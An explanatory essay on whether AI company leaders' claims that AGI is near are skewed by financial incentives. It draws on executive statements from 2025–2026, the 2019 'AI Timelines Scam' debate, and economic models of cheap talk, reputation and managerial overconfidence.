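# What AI executives stand to gain or lose by saying that transformative AI is near

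## The claims, the companies and the argument from incentives

A timeline claim is a public or private statement of when a given level of artificial intelligence (AI) will exist. Leaders of the largest AI companies often make such claims, usually for dates a few years away. They also raise capital, hire researchers, sell products and lobby governments, and their success at each depends partly on how soon listeners expect AI to match human ability. Critics have argued since at least 2019 that this self-interest makes the claims less trustworthy. Defenders answer that predicting a near date exposes an executive to embarrassment and regulation, so an executive who predicts one probably believes it.

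### What executives have claimed

On 21 January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "coming very, very soon". AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Son spoke at a press conference with President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to build computing infrastructure for AI (Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). A month later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, had said that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted both men.

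Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shortened his forecast twice in 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October two to three, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

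These statements commit their speakers to different degrees. Son gave no date. Amodei gave an earliest date, and "could come as early as 2026" stays true even if AGI arrives in 2040. Hassabis gave a window, so his October forecast will be wrong if late 2029 passes without AGI, though people would still have to agree on what counts as AGI.

### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most jobs with economic value. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set this definition beside the company's statement that Astra likely marks AGI's onset. Hassabis uses the term for a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that he has also proposed an Einstein Test, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general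 relativity. A model might do most paid office work and still fail that test. Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI, in a contract that leaked, as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields. This is a higher standard than matching an ordinary person across most intellectual work, but a lower one than superintelligence, which means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Headlines often blur the three. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman's rivals expect this to happen sooner than he does. However, "surpass human intelligence" could describe any of these levels. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing.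 Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

Whatever we call it, the technology was very capable by then. Astra could operate ordinary software directly, lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI judged that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. An executive who said in early 2025 that very capable AI was close had a financial interest in saying so, but the prediction was correct.

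### How AI companies pay for their models

A company that isn't listed on a stock exchange raises money in private rounds, creating new shares and selling them to a small group of investors, often venture capital funds and large technology companies. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for new shares in a company that both sides value at $90 billion before the deal. The company is then worth $100 billion on paper, and the new investors own 10% of it. If the two sides had valued it at $40 billion before the deal, the same money would have bought 20%. Founders and staff who hold shares therefore give up less of the company when the valuation is high.

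In a public offering the company sells shares to anyone who wants them. In the United States it must first file a prospectus, Form S-1, with the securities regulator. Afterwards the shares trade daily, and early investors and employees can sell theirs, usually after a waiting period.

In both settings the price depends on future profits, so it also depends on how soon investors expect them. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $1 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and they want a return of 15% a year for waiting. If that day is three years off, the whole company is worth about $660 billion to them now. If it is ten years off, the company is worth about $250 billion, even though they expect AGI to earn just as much.

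AI companies need unusually large sums because most of their costs come before their revenue. To train a model, engineers run large amounts of data through it on specialised chips (GPUs), adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. If each chip cost $30,000, the hardware would cost more than $3 billion, before buildings, power and salaries. The company can reuse the chips after a training run, but it has to secure them before it knows how good the model will be or who will pay for it.

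Altman described that gamble in a 2026 podcast interview, which 龙 summarised in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. When OpenAI first approached cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers about purchases on this scale, nearly all said that the idea was mad and that no industry worked that way. Microsoft was the first to agree. In early 2025 OpenAI still worried that revenue would not keep up with its computing orders, and it started side businesses partly to make use of the chips. Revenue then grew faster than anyone had expected, and Altman now calls the worry absurd. He argues that, in the long run, a modest profit margin on trillions of dollars of revenue would cover the cost of training. An investor who accepts that argument has to believe that AI will soon be worth trillions of dollars a year to customers.

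Hassabis's position is different because Google owns DeepMind and can fund it from its other businesses. But he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion from outside investors in May 2026. 澎湃新闻 lists Isomorphic's work among the reasons for his shorter forecast, so he has a stake in other people expecting AGI soon through the same company whose work supports his forecast.

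### The argument from incentives

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Executives of AI companies gain when listeners expect AGI soon.
2. The prospect of that gain affects what the executives say, or what they come to believe.
3. So their claims that AGI is near are weaker evidence than they look.

The easiest part of the argument to support is that executives gain from saying transformative AI is near. Barfield notes that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. A reasonable objection is that an executive could attract most of the same money and attention, with much less of the fear, by saying that AGI is far off but that ordinary AI products will transform every industry. This works well for a company that sells software, but less well for one that must pay for its next training run before the current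 one has earned back its cost, because that company needs investors who expect the next model to be far better.

It is harder to show that the gain changes what executives say. A critic would have to know what Altman or Amodei would have forecast with no shares and no payroll to meet, and nobody can observe that. The gain could lead executives to exaggerate deliberately, or it could shape what they sincerely believe, since someone who spends all day persuading investors may end up persuaded too. *AGI Hype*, a forum post that argues the critics' side, concedes that outsiders can analyse incentives but cannot produce evidence of intentions.

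The argument from incentives is therefore only a reason to give less weight to the claim that transformative AI is near. It doesn't establish how much less, or when transformative AI will arrive.

### The counter-argument

Defenders of the executives start from costs:

1. An executive who names a date and misses it loses credibility with investors, recruits and officials.
2. A date that alarms the public invites governments to regulate the company.
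3. So an executive would not make the claim without believing it.

An executive loses credibility over a missed prediction only if people can tell that the date has passed. Hassabis runs that risk because he gave a window, while Son hardly does, because "very, very soon" has no clear end date. Any embarrassment also comes years after the company has raised its money, when the executive may be very rich or in another job.

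Provoking regulation is a loss only for executives who do not want to be regulated, and by autumn 2026 several said that they did. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown and for outside governance, while President Trump, the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the fears. An executive might welcome rules because they would bind competitors as well. In the October interview in which he shortened his forecast, Hassabis also warned against haste, saying that bad regulation is worse than none.

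*AGI Hype* goes further and treats regulation aimed at AGI as a benefit to the industry. If AGI does not arrive and lawmakers have focused on extinction and runaway machines, companies can keep selling ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or market power. Had lawmakers focused on ordinary AI instead, those rules would exist and cost the companies money. If AGI does arrive, present business models probably stop mattering, and the effect of either kind of regulation on the industry is unclear. By this reasoning, a company does best to keep lawmakers talking about AGI. The argument is weak because it assumes that lawmakers have a fixed amount of attention, when public fear could just as well produce rules of both kinds.

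Even if both downsides are real and large, the counter-argument shows only that executives are sincere. Sincere forecasters can be wrong, and the critics already allow that self-interest may have biased sincere beliefs. The two arguments therefore conflict only over whether executives are lying, and someone could accept that Amodei means every word and still discount his forecast.

### Why a motive does not make a claim false

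An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain even on a dry day, but the motive has no effect on the weather. If the seller forecasts rain every morning, a sensible customer ignores the forecast and looks at the sky. The customer would be foolish to conclude that the day will be fine just because the seller predicts rain.

Discounting an executive's timeline claim likewise leaves open when AGI will arrive. Listeners have to judge that from other evidence, such as what current models can do, how fast they have improved, and what forecasters with less at stake expect. They can check much of this without trusting the executive. Anyone with access to Astra, for example, can check whether it completes a tax return correctly. The speaker's interest matters much more when a claim can't yet be checked, as with a prediction made in October 2026 that AGI would exist by October 2029.

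People on every side also have a stake in the debate, so a reader who dismissed them all for that reason would have few people left to listen to. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that some executives want to slow down, so Huang has an interest in calling those executives' fears "made up". Universities and think tanks become more valuable when a new technology seems to need expert guidance.

### Where the criticism came from

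The best-known early version of the argument is "The AI Timelines Scam", a blog post that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor published in July 2019. Taylor's central claim was that predicting a breakthrough soon brings in more funding. One example was the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Its founder, Henry Markram, had predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. Taylor argued that fear of falling behind also attracts funding, and compared talk of rivals reaching AGI first to the "missile gap" of the Cold War and to Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, a government programme that spent about $400 million trying to build intelligent computers and largely failed. Taylor also thought that the field protected short timelines by dismissing critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom researchers told to propose an alternative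 or stop complaining in the press. The post described social pressures and did not assess the technical case for near AGI. It cited a figure of 73% of technology executives expecting AGI within ten years as a sign that these pressures were having an effect.

The replies contain most of the objections that people still make. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed, for roughly Taylor's reasons, that business was probably too optimistic, but pointed out that this did not make the opposite view right. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He also thought that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, in which case Taylor's should not change anyone's mind. Taylor denied that an honest essay of that kind would be as strong. Others said that researchers were under pressure to favour long timelines,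 since many remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and considered long timelines the respectable position. Several objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, while the post mostly described bias.

Six years later, one of the commenters returned to the thread and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. This shows that a reader who took the boosters' profit motive as a reason to expect the opposite would have been misled. It doesn't refute Taylor, whose point was about how much to trust such people.

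By March 2025, news agencies were reporting the argument. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He also saw a commercial motive in the warnings of danger, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone dependent on that company. Barfield also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey didn't ask when AGI might arrive, and it came well before Astra. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave AFP an explanation that doesn't involve salesmanship: people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting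 on them.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, went further that June, arguing that AGI has no precise meaning and refers to no imminent technology, and that the word helps executives attract private capital and public money while avoiding accountability. They connected it to Stargate and to a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation that the House of Representatives had passed. The variety of definitions supports part of their argument, since a claim with no fixed meaning is hard to test and easy to sell. But whether the technology was imminent can't be determined from executives' incentives. Hanna and Bender also had an interest of their own, since the article recommends their book, *The AI Con*.

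## How much a forecast tells you when the forecaster has a stake

If executives gain by saying that AGI is near, listeners should give their claims less weight, but how much less? Economists have modeled this kind of problem since the early 1980s. Their models apply to any interested forecaster, meaning one who gains or loses depending on how listeners act on the forecast. Most of the models start from cheap talk, which is a message that takes no effort or expense to send and that listeners can't check when they receive it. A remark at a press conference that AGI is three years away is a nearly pure example.

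### One executive and one investor

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model. A common version of it, with an executive and an investor in the two roles, goes like this:

1. A number between 0 and 1, the state, measures how near AGI is. 0 is the latest date the investor thinks possible and 1 is the earliest. All values are equally likely, and only the executive knows the true one.
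2. The executive sends the investor a message.
3. The investor picks an action between 0 and 1, such as how much to invest. The ideal action equals the state, and the investor's loss is the square of the gap between the two.
4. The executive wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b, the bias. The executive's loss is the square of the gap between the action and that target.

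With a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.5, the executive wants the investor to act as if the state were 0.6. The executive doesn't want the investor to act as if it were 1, perhaps because the company would then buy more computing than it could pay for.

Exact messages don't work. If the investor believed every number, the executive would add 0.1 to each. The investor would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would start adding 0.2, and so on. Vague messages can work, because an executive who overstates has to claim the next category up, which may push the investor further than the executive wants.

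Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the executive reveals only which of several intervals the state falls in. (Their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem was right.) Call the boundaries of the intervals a(0) = 0, a(1), and so on up to a(N) = 1. The investor hears the message and acts on the midpoint of that interval. An executive whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the executive's target, a(i) + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, works through the algebra, which gives

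a(i+1) − a(i) = a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, so more bullish claims are vaguer. The lengths of the N intervals must add up to 1 and the first must have positive length, which is possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

If b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is below 1, but three give 1.2, so the executive can convey only two things, "not soon" and "soon". "Not soon" covers the interval from 0 to 0.3, and "soon" covers the interval from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.4 longer. The investor acts on 0.15 after hearing "not soon" and on 0.65 after hearing "soon". An executive at exactly 0.3 wants the investor to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each of those two values.

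"Soon" therefore covers 70% of cases, including those where the state is between 0.3 and 0.5 and AGI is further away than the investor would have guessed before hearing anything.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of cases covered by the most bullish message | Investor's expected loss, as a share of the loss with no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 19% |
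| 0.1 | 2 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses a formula from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which applies the Crawford–Sobel model to the honesty of language models. The investor's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths, divided by 12. At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without a forecast, so even a forecast limited to two words is quite useful. Once b reaches 1/4, the "not soon" interval shrinks to zero, so the executive always says "soon" and the investor learns nothing.

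The table shows the best case for each level of bias. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the investor ignores every message, so the executive has no reason to choose messages carefully.

At b = 0.1 the investor's average action is 0.5, the same as with no forecast, because the investor allows for the executive's bias. The executive's expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the investor always learned the exact state, so the executive would do better under complete honesty but can't credibly promise it. If exaggerating about AGI does raise more money on average, as critics claim, some listeners must not be discounting enough.

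The model also assumes that what the executive wants listeners to do depends on the truth. Wolitzky points out that if the listener has two possible actions and the speaker prefers the same one whatever the facts, cheap talk conveys nothing. It isn't obvious which assumption fits AI companies better. A chief executive who has ordered years' worth of chips could go bankrupt if AGI arrives a decade late, so has some reason to want investors to be roughly right. A founder who can sell shares in the next funding round has less reason to want that.

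A comparison may be credible even when the speaker only wants money. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, which Wolitzky presents, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. Praise for both would be worthless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an investor might reasonably ignore "AGI is near" but listen when the same executive says that AI will master programming before housework. This reasoning fails if the company earns more from one than from the other.

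### Statements against interest

The same reasoning works with percentages. Suppose listeners think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near and, for now, that the executive knows whether it is. The executive says "soon" 90% of the time if they believe it and 60% of the time if they don't.

Out of 100 such cases, AGI is near in 30, and the executive says "soon" in 27 of them. AGI isn't near in the other 70, and the executive says "soon" in 42 of those. The executive therefore says "soon" 69 times and is right 27 times, or 39%. The executive says "not soon" 31 times, and AGI is near in three of those cases, or about 10%.

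Hearing "soon" raises the listeners' estimate that AGI is near by nine percentage points, while hearing "not soon" lowers it by twenty. "Not soon" is a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker if listeners believe it. It changes the estimate more because this executive rarely says it when AGI is near. "Soon" is still weak evidence that AGI is near. It would be evidence against only if the executive said it more often when AGI was not near than when it was.

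Listeners can recognise a statement against interest only if they know what the speaker's interest is. Saying "AGI is decades away" might suit a firm that sells ordinary office software, because its customers would otherwise wait for something better. A company's warning that AI is dangerous is a statement against interest only if the company loses when people believe it, and Kersting disputed that the company does lose.

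The example also assumed that the executive knows whether AGI is near, which no executive does. Suppose the executive believes AGI is near 80% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't, and talks as before. Hearing "soon" then raises the listeners' estimate from 30% to only 34%, and hearing "not soon" lowers it to 18%. Listeners would have reason to discount even an honest executive's forecast, because the executive doesn't know the answer. Executives do see unreleased models and the results of training runs before anyone else, but this probably helps them more in predicting next year's products than in predicting when AGI will arrive.

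### When listeners don't know the bias

In both examples the listeners knew how biased the executive was. In practice they have to guess, and the claim itself may affect the guess.

*Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) studies analysts who forecast company earnings and may want to flatter the companies they cover. When an average analyst forecast earnings 10 cents a share above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it. When the forecast was 10 cents below, actual earnings were 13 cents below. Investors seemed to know this. A forecast above the consensus raised the share price by 0.15% on the day, while one equally far below lowered it by 0.7%. If most of the analyst's earlier forecasts had been too optimistic, a forecast above the consensus didn't raise the price at all.

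The paper explains this with a model in which some analysts are honest, others exaggerate, and investors can't tell which is which. A very optimistic forecast makes investors suspect that the analyst is exaggerating, so each further bit of optimism moves them less and, past a certain point, not at all. If listeners treat AI executives the same way, an executive who predicts transformative AI within one year will persuade them of little more than one who predicts it within three.

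Blanes i Vidal describes an earlier model by Morgan and Stocken in which an unbiased adviser can convey sufficiently bad news but not good news, because a biased adviser would say the same thing. An executive who sincerely expects AGI in 2028 has the same problem, and sounding more sincere won't solve it.

However, investors could learn from the analysts' record, because companies report earnings regularly and anyone could compare thousands of forecasts with the results. Nobody has a record like that for AGI, so any figure for how often executives say "soon" without believing it, including the 60% above, is a guess.

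### Investors, officials and rivals listening together

An executive speaking at a launch event reaches investors, officials, recruits and competitors at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes how a second audience affects a speaker's honesty. The speaker in the model knows which of two states is true and cares how both audiences react.

To see how it works, suppose an executive wants investors to think AGI is near and regulators to think it is far off. In private, the executive would tell each audience what suits the company, so neither could believe a word. In public there can be only one message. Say the payoffs from telling the truth instead of lying are as follows:

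| | With investors | With regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| AGI is far off | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Both totals are positive, so the executive does best by telling the truth in public, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

Fear of regulation can keep executives honest only if investors' reactions matter more to them when AGI is near and regulators' reactions matter more when it isn't. Suppose that convincing investors AGI is near is worth 3 to an executive and avoiding strict regulation is worth 2, whether or not AGI is near. The executive will then always say "near", and nobody will learn anything from the forecast. Strict rules would probably cost a company most when AGI really is near, because they would hold back a more valuable product, and this makes the condition harder to meet. If the executive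 welcomes regulation, as some say they do, the prospect of it gives them no incentive to be honest.

A speaker who would be honest with one audience in private can also become less honest when a second audience is listening. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that would be truthful with its investors in private but always wants to discourage a rival from entering the market. If the firm cares more about the rival than about the investors, its public statements lose credibility with investors too. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second listener changed what senders conveyed to the first. AI executives have more than two audiences, though, and nobody has measured what they stand to gain or lose with any of them.

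### Reputation

The discussion so far assumes that the executive speaks only once. Someone who expects to speak again has a reason to be accurate now, because listeners will remember. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and learn about them from experience. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when a speaker gains by exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), writing about secret intelligence, note that speakers in models of this kind typically build trust first and exploit it later.

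A good record is therefore evidence, but it doesn't guarantee the next forecast. Executives who said in early 2025 that very capable AI was close have earned some credibility. But they would now gain more by exaggerating than they would have then, and the temptation is greatest when the money at stake is large compared with what the executive's reputation will be worth afterwards.

Reputation is also slow to expose dishonest forecasters when honest ones are often wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose private information is unreliable. It shows that opportunists can then mislead a market repeatedly without being fully found out, because each wrong forecast could have been an honest mistake.

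Suppose listeners think an executive is as likely to be honest as opportunistic, and that honest forecasters miss their dates 40% of the time and opportunists 60%. After one miss, the chance that the executive is honest falls from 50% to 40%. After five misses in a row, it is 12%. With three-year forecasts made one after another, five misses would take fifteen years. If honest forecasters never missed, one miss would prove the executive opportunistic. Predictions about next year's models build up a record much faster, so they are a better test of an executive's honesty than predictions of AGI. This assumes that listeners keep track of misses and punish them, and whether they do is a separate question.

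Some forecasters care more about appearing skilled than about money. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied them in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). If the audience takes forecasts at face value and later compares them with the outcome, a forecaster who wants to seem well informed moves their forecast towards the consensus. Once the audience allows for this, forecasters stop doing it, but their forecasts become imprecise. In a contest where only the best forecast wins a prize, forecasts spread out instead, because forecasters gain little from being right along with everyone else. An executive who hopes to be remembered as the first to predict AGI is in something like that contest, and would have a reason to name an unusual date even without owning any shares.

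*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists consulting more experts among the remedies for a biased one, along with longer conversations and contracts. *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) shows that when enough informed traders each hold a separate piece of evidence about an asset, none of them can move the price much alone, and they can credibly reveal whether their evidence is good or bad. They still can't credibly reveal how strong it is, since anyone who had bought the asset would claim to be certain. This model fits the leaders of AI companies poorly, because there are only a handful of them and a single remark can move markets. They also draw much of their evidence from the same trends, so agreement among five of them tells listeners much less than five independent opinions would.

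### Demonstrations and spending

Executives can show people what their systems do instead of relying on talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it.

If information can be checked in this way, withholding it reveals a lot. Suppose three companies have models that score 40, 60 and 80 on a test that anyone can verify. If none of them publishes, investors assume each scored 60, the average. The company with 80 therefore publishes. Investors now assume that the other two average 50, so the company with 60 publishes too, and everyone can work out that the last one scored 40.

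Demonstrations of AI follow this logic only partly. A company may keep a result secret to avoid helping competitors or hackers, so silence doesn't prove that it has nothing to show. It also chooses which tasks to demonstrate. The main limit is that a demonstration shows only what a system can do today, so an executive's forecast of how long the remaining steps to AGI will take is still cheap talk.

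A forecaster can also gain credibility through a costly signal, an act or statement that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe the forecast. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) added "burned money", or openly wasteful spending, to the Crawford–Sobel model and found that it can create new equilibria. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, proved their conjecture that the equilibria change continuously as the most a speaker can burn approaches zero, so a token expense adds little to cheap talk.

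Defenders of AI executives can point to their companies' heavy spending on data centres as evidence that the executives believe AGI is near. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $12 billion if AGI is near but only $6 billion if it isn't. Suppose also that convincing investors that AGI is near is worth $3 billion to the company's owners. Owners who doubt that AGI is near would lose $4 billion to gain $3 billion, so they wouldn't build, and investors could take construction as a sign of belief. But if outside investors bear half of any loss, the doubting owners would lose only $2 billion to gain the same $3 billion, so they would build anyway. Construction is even weaker evidence if the company can use the chips profitably for ordinary AI products, because then the data centre may make money even if AGI is decades away.

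A plan to spend $500 billion is much weaker evidence that an executive believes a forecast than $500 billion already spent, because announcing a plan costs far less than carrying it out. The evidence is clearest when executives stand to lose their own money if they are wrong. They take that risk when they bind themselves to hold all their shares until the date they have named and, to some extent, when they repeat a forecast where the law makes them liable for false statements.

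## Lying, sincere optimism, selection and self-fulfilling promises

An executive who risks personal wealth on a forecast probably believes it, but may still be wrong. Suppose an executive says in 2026 that AGI will exist by 2029, but it takes until 2040. There are at least four possible explanations for the wrong forecast, and only one requires the executive to have lied.

### Four explanations for a date that is too early

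The simplest explanation is deliberate exaggeration. The executive privately expects AGI around 2040 but says 2029, because the earlier date brings in more money.

The executive may instead sincerely expect AGI in 2029 because of optimism bias, the tendency to expect better or earlier results than occur. Self-interest can also produce this sincere expectation. Someone who will be rich if AGI arrives soon may accept encouraging results quickly and look hard for faults in discouraging ones, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

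A selection effect can make founders' predictions of AGI too early even if self-interest never influences anyone's judgement, because the people who found and lead AGI companies are those who believe AGI is near. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2045, and 1,000 researchers make honest estimates that follow a bell curve with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of ten years. If everyone who expects AGI before 2035 starts a company, there will be about 160 founders, and their average estimate will be 2030, fifteen years too early.

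Suppose instead that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the estimates centre on that year. About 690 researchers would start companies, and their average estimate would be 2025. A fifteen-year change in the true date moves the founders' average by only five years. Listeners would learn more from the number of founders than from the dates they gave.

Finally, a promise may attract the resources needed to fulfil it. For example, an executive who thinks AGI is possible by 2029 if investors pay for enough computing may say "2029" in the hope that they will. If they don't, the date will prove too early.

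| Explanation | Does the executive privately believe the public date? | What else we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | No | Earlier dates when money is at stake and nobody can check; private plans that assume a later date |
| Optimism bias | Yes | The same mistake in private plans and personal investments |
| Selection effect | Yes | Founders who held the view before they had a company; doubters who work elsewhere |
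| Self-fulfilling promise | Only if the money arrives | Faster progress after funding; missed dates when funding falls short |

### What managers' forecasts show

Researchers can't yet measure the bias in executives' AGI forecasts, but they have compared thousands of ordinary managers' forecasts with what happened. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a quarterly survey of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year and gave a low and a high figure, each with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would fall beyond it. The return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts. The executives' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the range that held 80%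 of actual one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 was 42.2 points wide.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examines 14,800 forecasts of stock market returns that executives gave in a university survey. The executives were probably sincere, since they had little to gain by misleading the survey about the whole market. Their expected returns showed no systematic bias, but they were too certain and gave ranges that were far too narrow. The actual return fell below their low figure 30.5% of the time and above their high figure 33.2% of the time.

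An overconfident forecast that AGI is near is more likely to be too early than too late. When Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, his forecast could have been too late by at most three years, but too early by decades. Ben-David and colleagues also found that the finance chiefs with the narrowest ranges tended to be the most optimistic about their own companies.

Company earnings forecasts, where managers do have something to gain, provide better evidence of deliberate bias. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) examined 955 annual earnings forecasts that 600 companies issued between 1996 and 2000. It estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts. When they are hard to predict, investors can't easily tell a dishonest forecast from an unlucky one.

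In those conditions, companies in financial trouble gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably to reassure investors. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms gave more pessimistic forecasts than others, presumably to discourage newcomers. A general tendency towards optimism would explain the first result but not the second, so at least some of these managers were probably adjusting their forecasts on purpose. In the 2005 published version, Rogers and Stocken also looked at insider trading and the threat of lawsuits, and again found that managers' willingness to mislead depended on how easily the market could catch them.

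Rogers and Stocken also found in their working paper that investors discounted good news for its likely bias but took bad news at face value, even though forecasts containing bad news were about as over-optimistic as the others. Likewise, an executive who moves a predicted date for AGI from 2027 to 2029 may seem candid while still predicting AGI too early.

The other result counts against the critics. Frankel, McNichols and Wilson found in 1995 that forecasts made around fundraising were unbiased, so managers evidently don't exaggerate whenever they need money. For that reason, Rogers and Stocken didn't examine fundraising as a motive, and they noted that the threat of lawsuits is severe at such times. The critics could still be right about AGI if investors find it much harder to sue over a date for AGI than over an earnings forecast.

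### Overconfident chief executives

A sincere optimist should be willing to bet on the forecast. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) applied this idea to chief executives of large American companies. Most chief executives have too much of their wealth in their own company, so a cautious one sells shares or cashes in share options when possible. The paper classed those who persistently failed to do so as overconfident.

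*CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (Hribar and Yang, 2016) applied a similar test to 3,305 chief executives at 2,179 companies, using 28,211 forecasts from 2001 to 2010. It classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options they could have cashed in when the shares were on average at least 67% above the price the options let them pay. These chief executives missed their own earnings forecasts more often than others did. Their forecasts were more optimistic, and when they gave a range, it was narrower. If they had kept their options because they knew something good about the company, their forecasts should not have been more biased than those of other chief executives.

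Hribar and Yang got similar results when they measured overconfidence by how often the press described a chief executive as confident or optimistic rather than cautious. However, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.04, so they mostly identified different people. The results support the idea that confident executives forecast too optimistically, but they don't provide a reliable way to tell who those executives are.

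AI executives may also not resemble the overconfident chief executives in Malmendier and Tate's study. Those executives invested too much when their companies had plenty of cash, but cut back when they needed outside money, because they thought it was too expensive. By the same logic, an executive who was sure that AGI was three years away should hate selling shares at today's price. Yet leaders of AI companies sell shares in very large amounts, perhaps because they are less sure than they sound, or because they have no other way to pay for the next training run.

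Sincere optimism can also turn into lying. *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) studied 49 companies that faced enforcement action from the US securities regulator over their accounts. About a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that wasn't necessarily deliberate. But the optimistic figures were hard to match, and these companies were more likely to misstate their earnings on purpose in later periods. The evidence that executives' overconfidence caused this was mixed among the 49 companies, although the study did find a link in two larger samples.

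An AI executive could follow the same path. Someone might sincerely predict AGI by 2028, raise $20 billion on that basis, see disappointing results in 2027, and then repeat the date while no longer believing it, because the next funding round depends on it.

### From earnings to AGI

We can't work out from any of these studies how many years to add to an executive's forecast. Managers learn within a year or so whether an earnings forecast was right, but nobody who forecasts AGI gets feedback that quickly.

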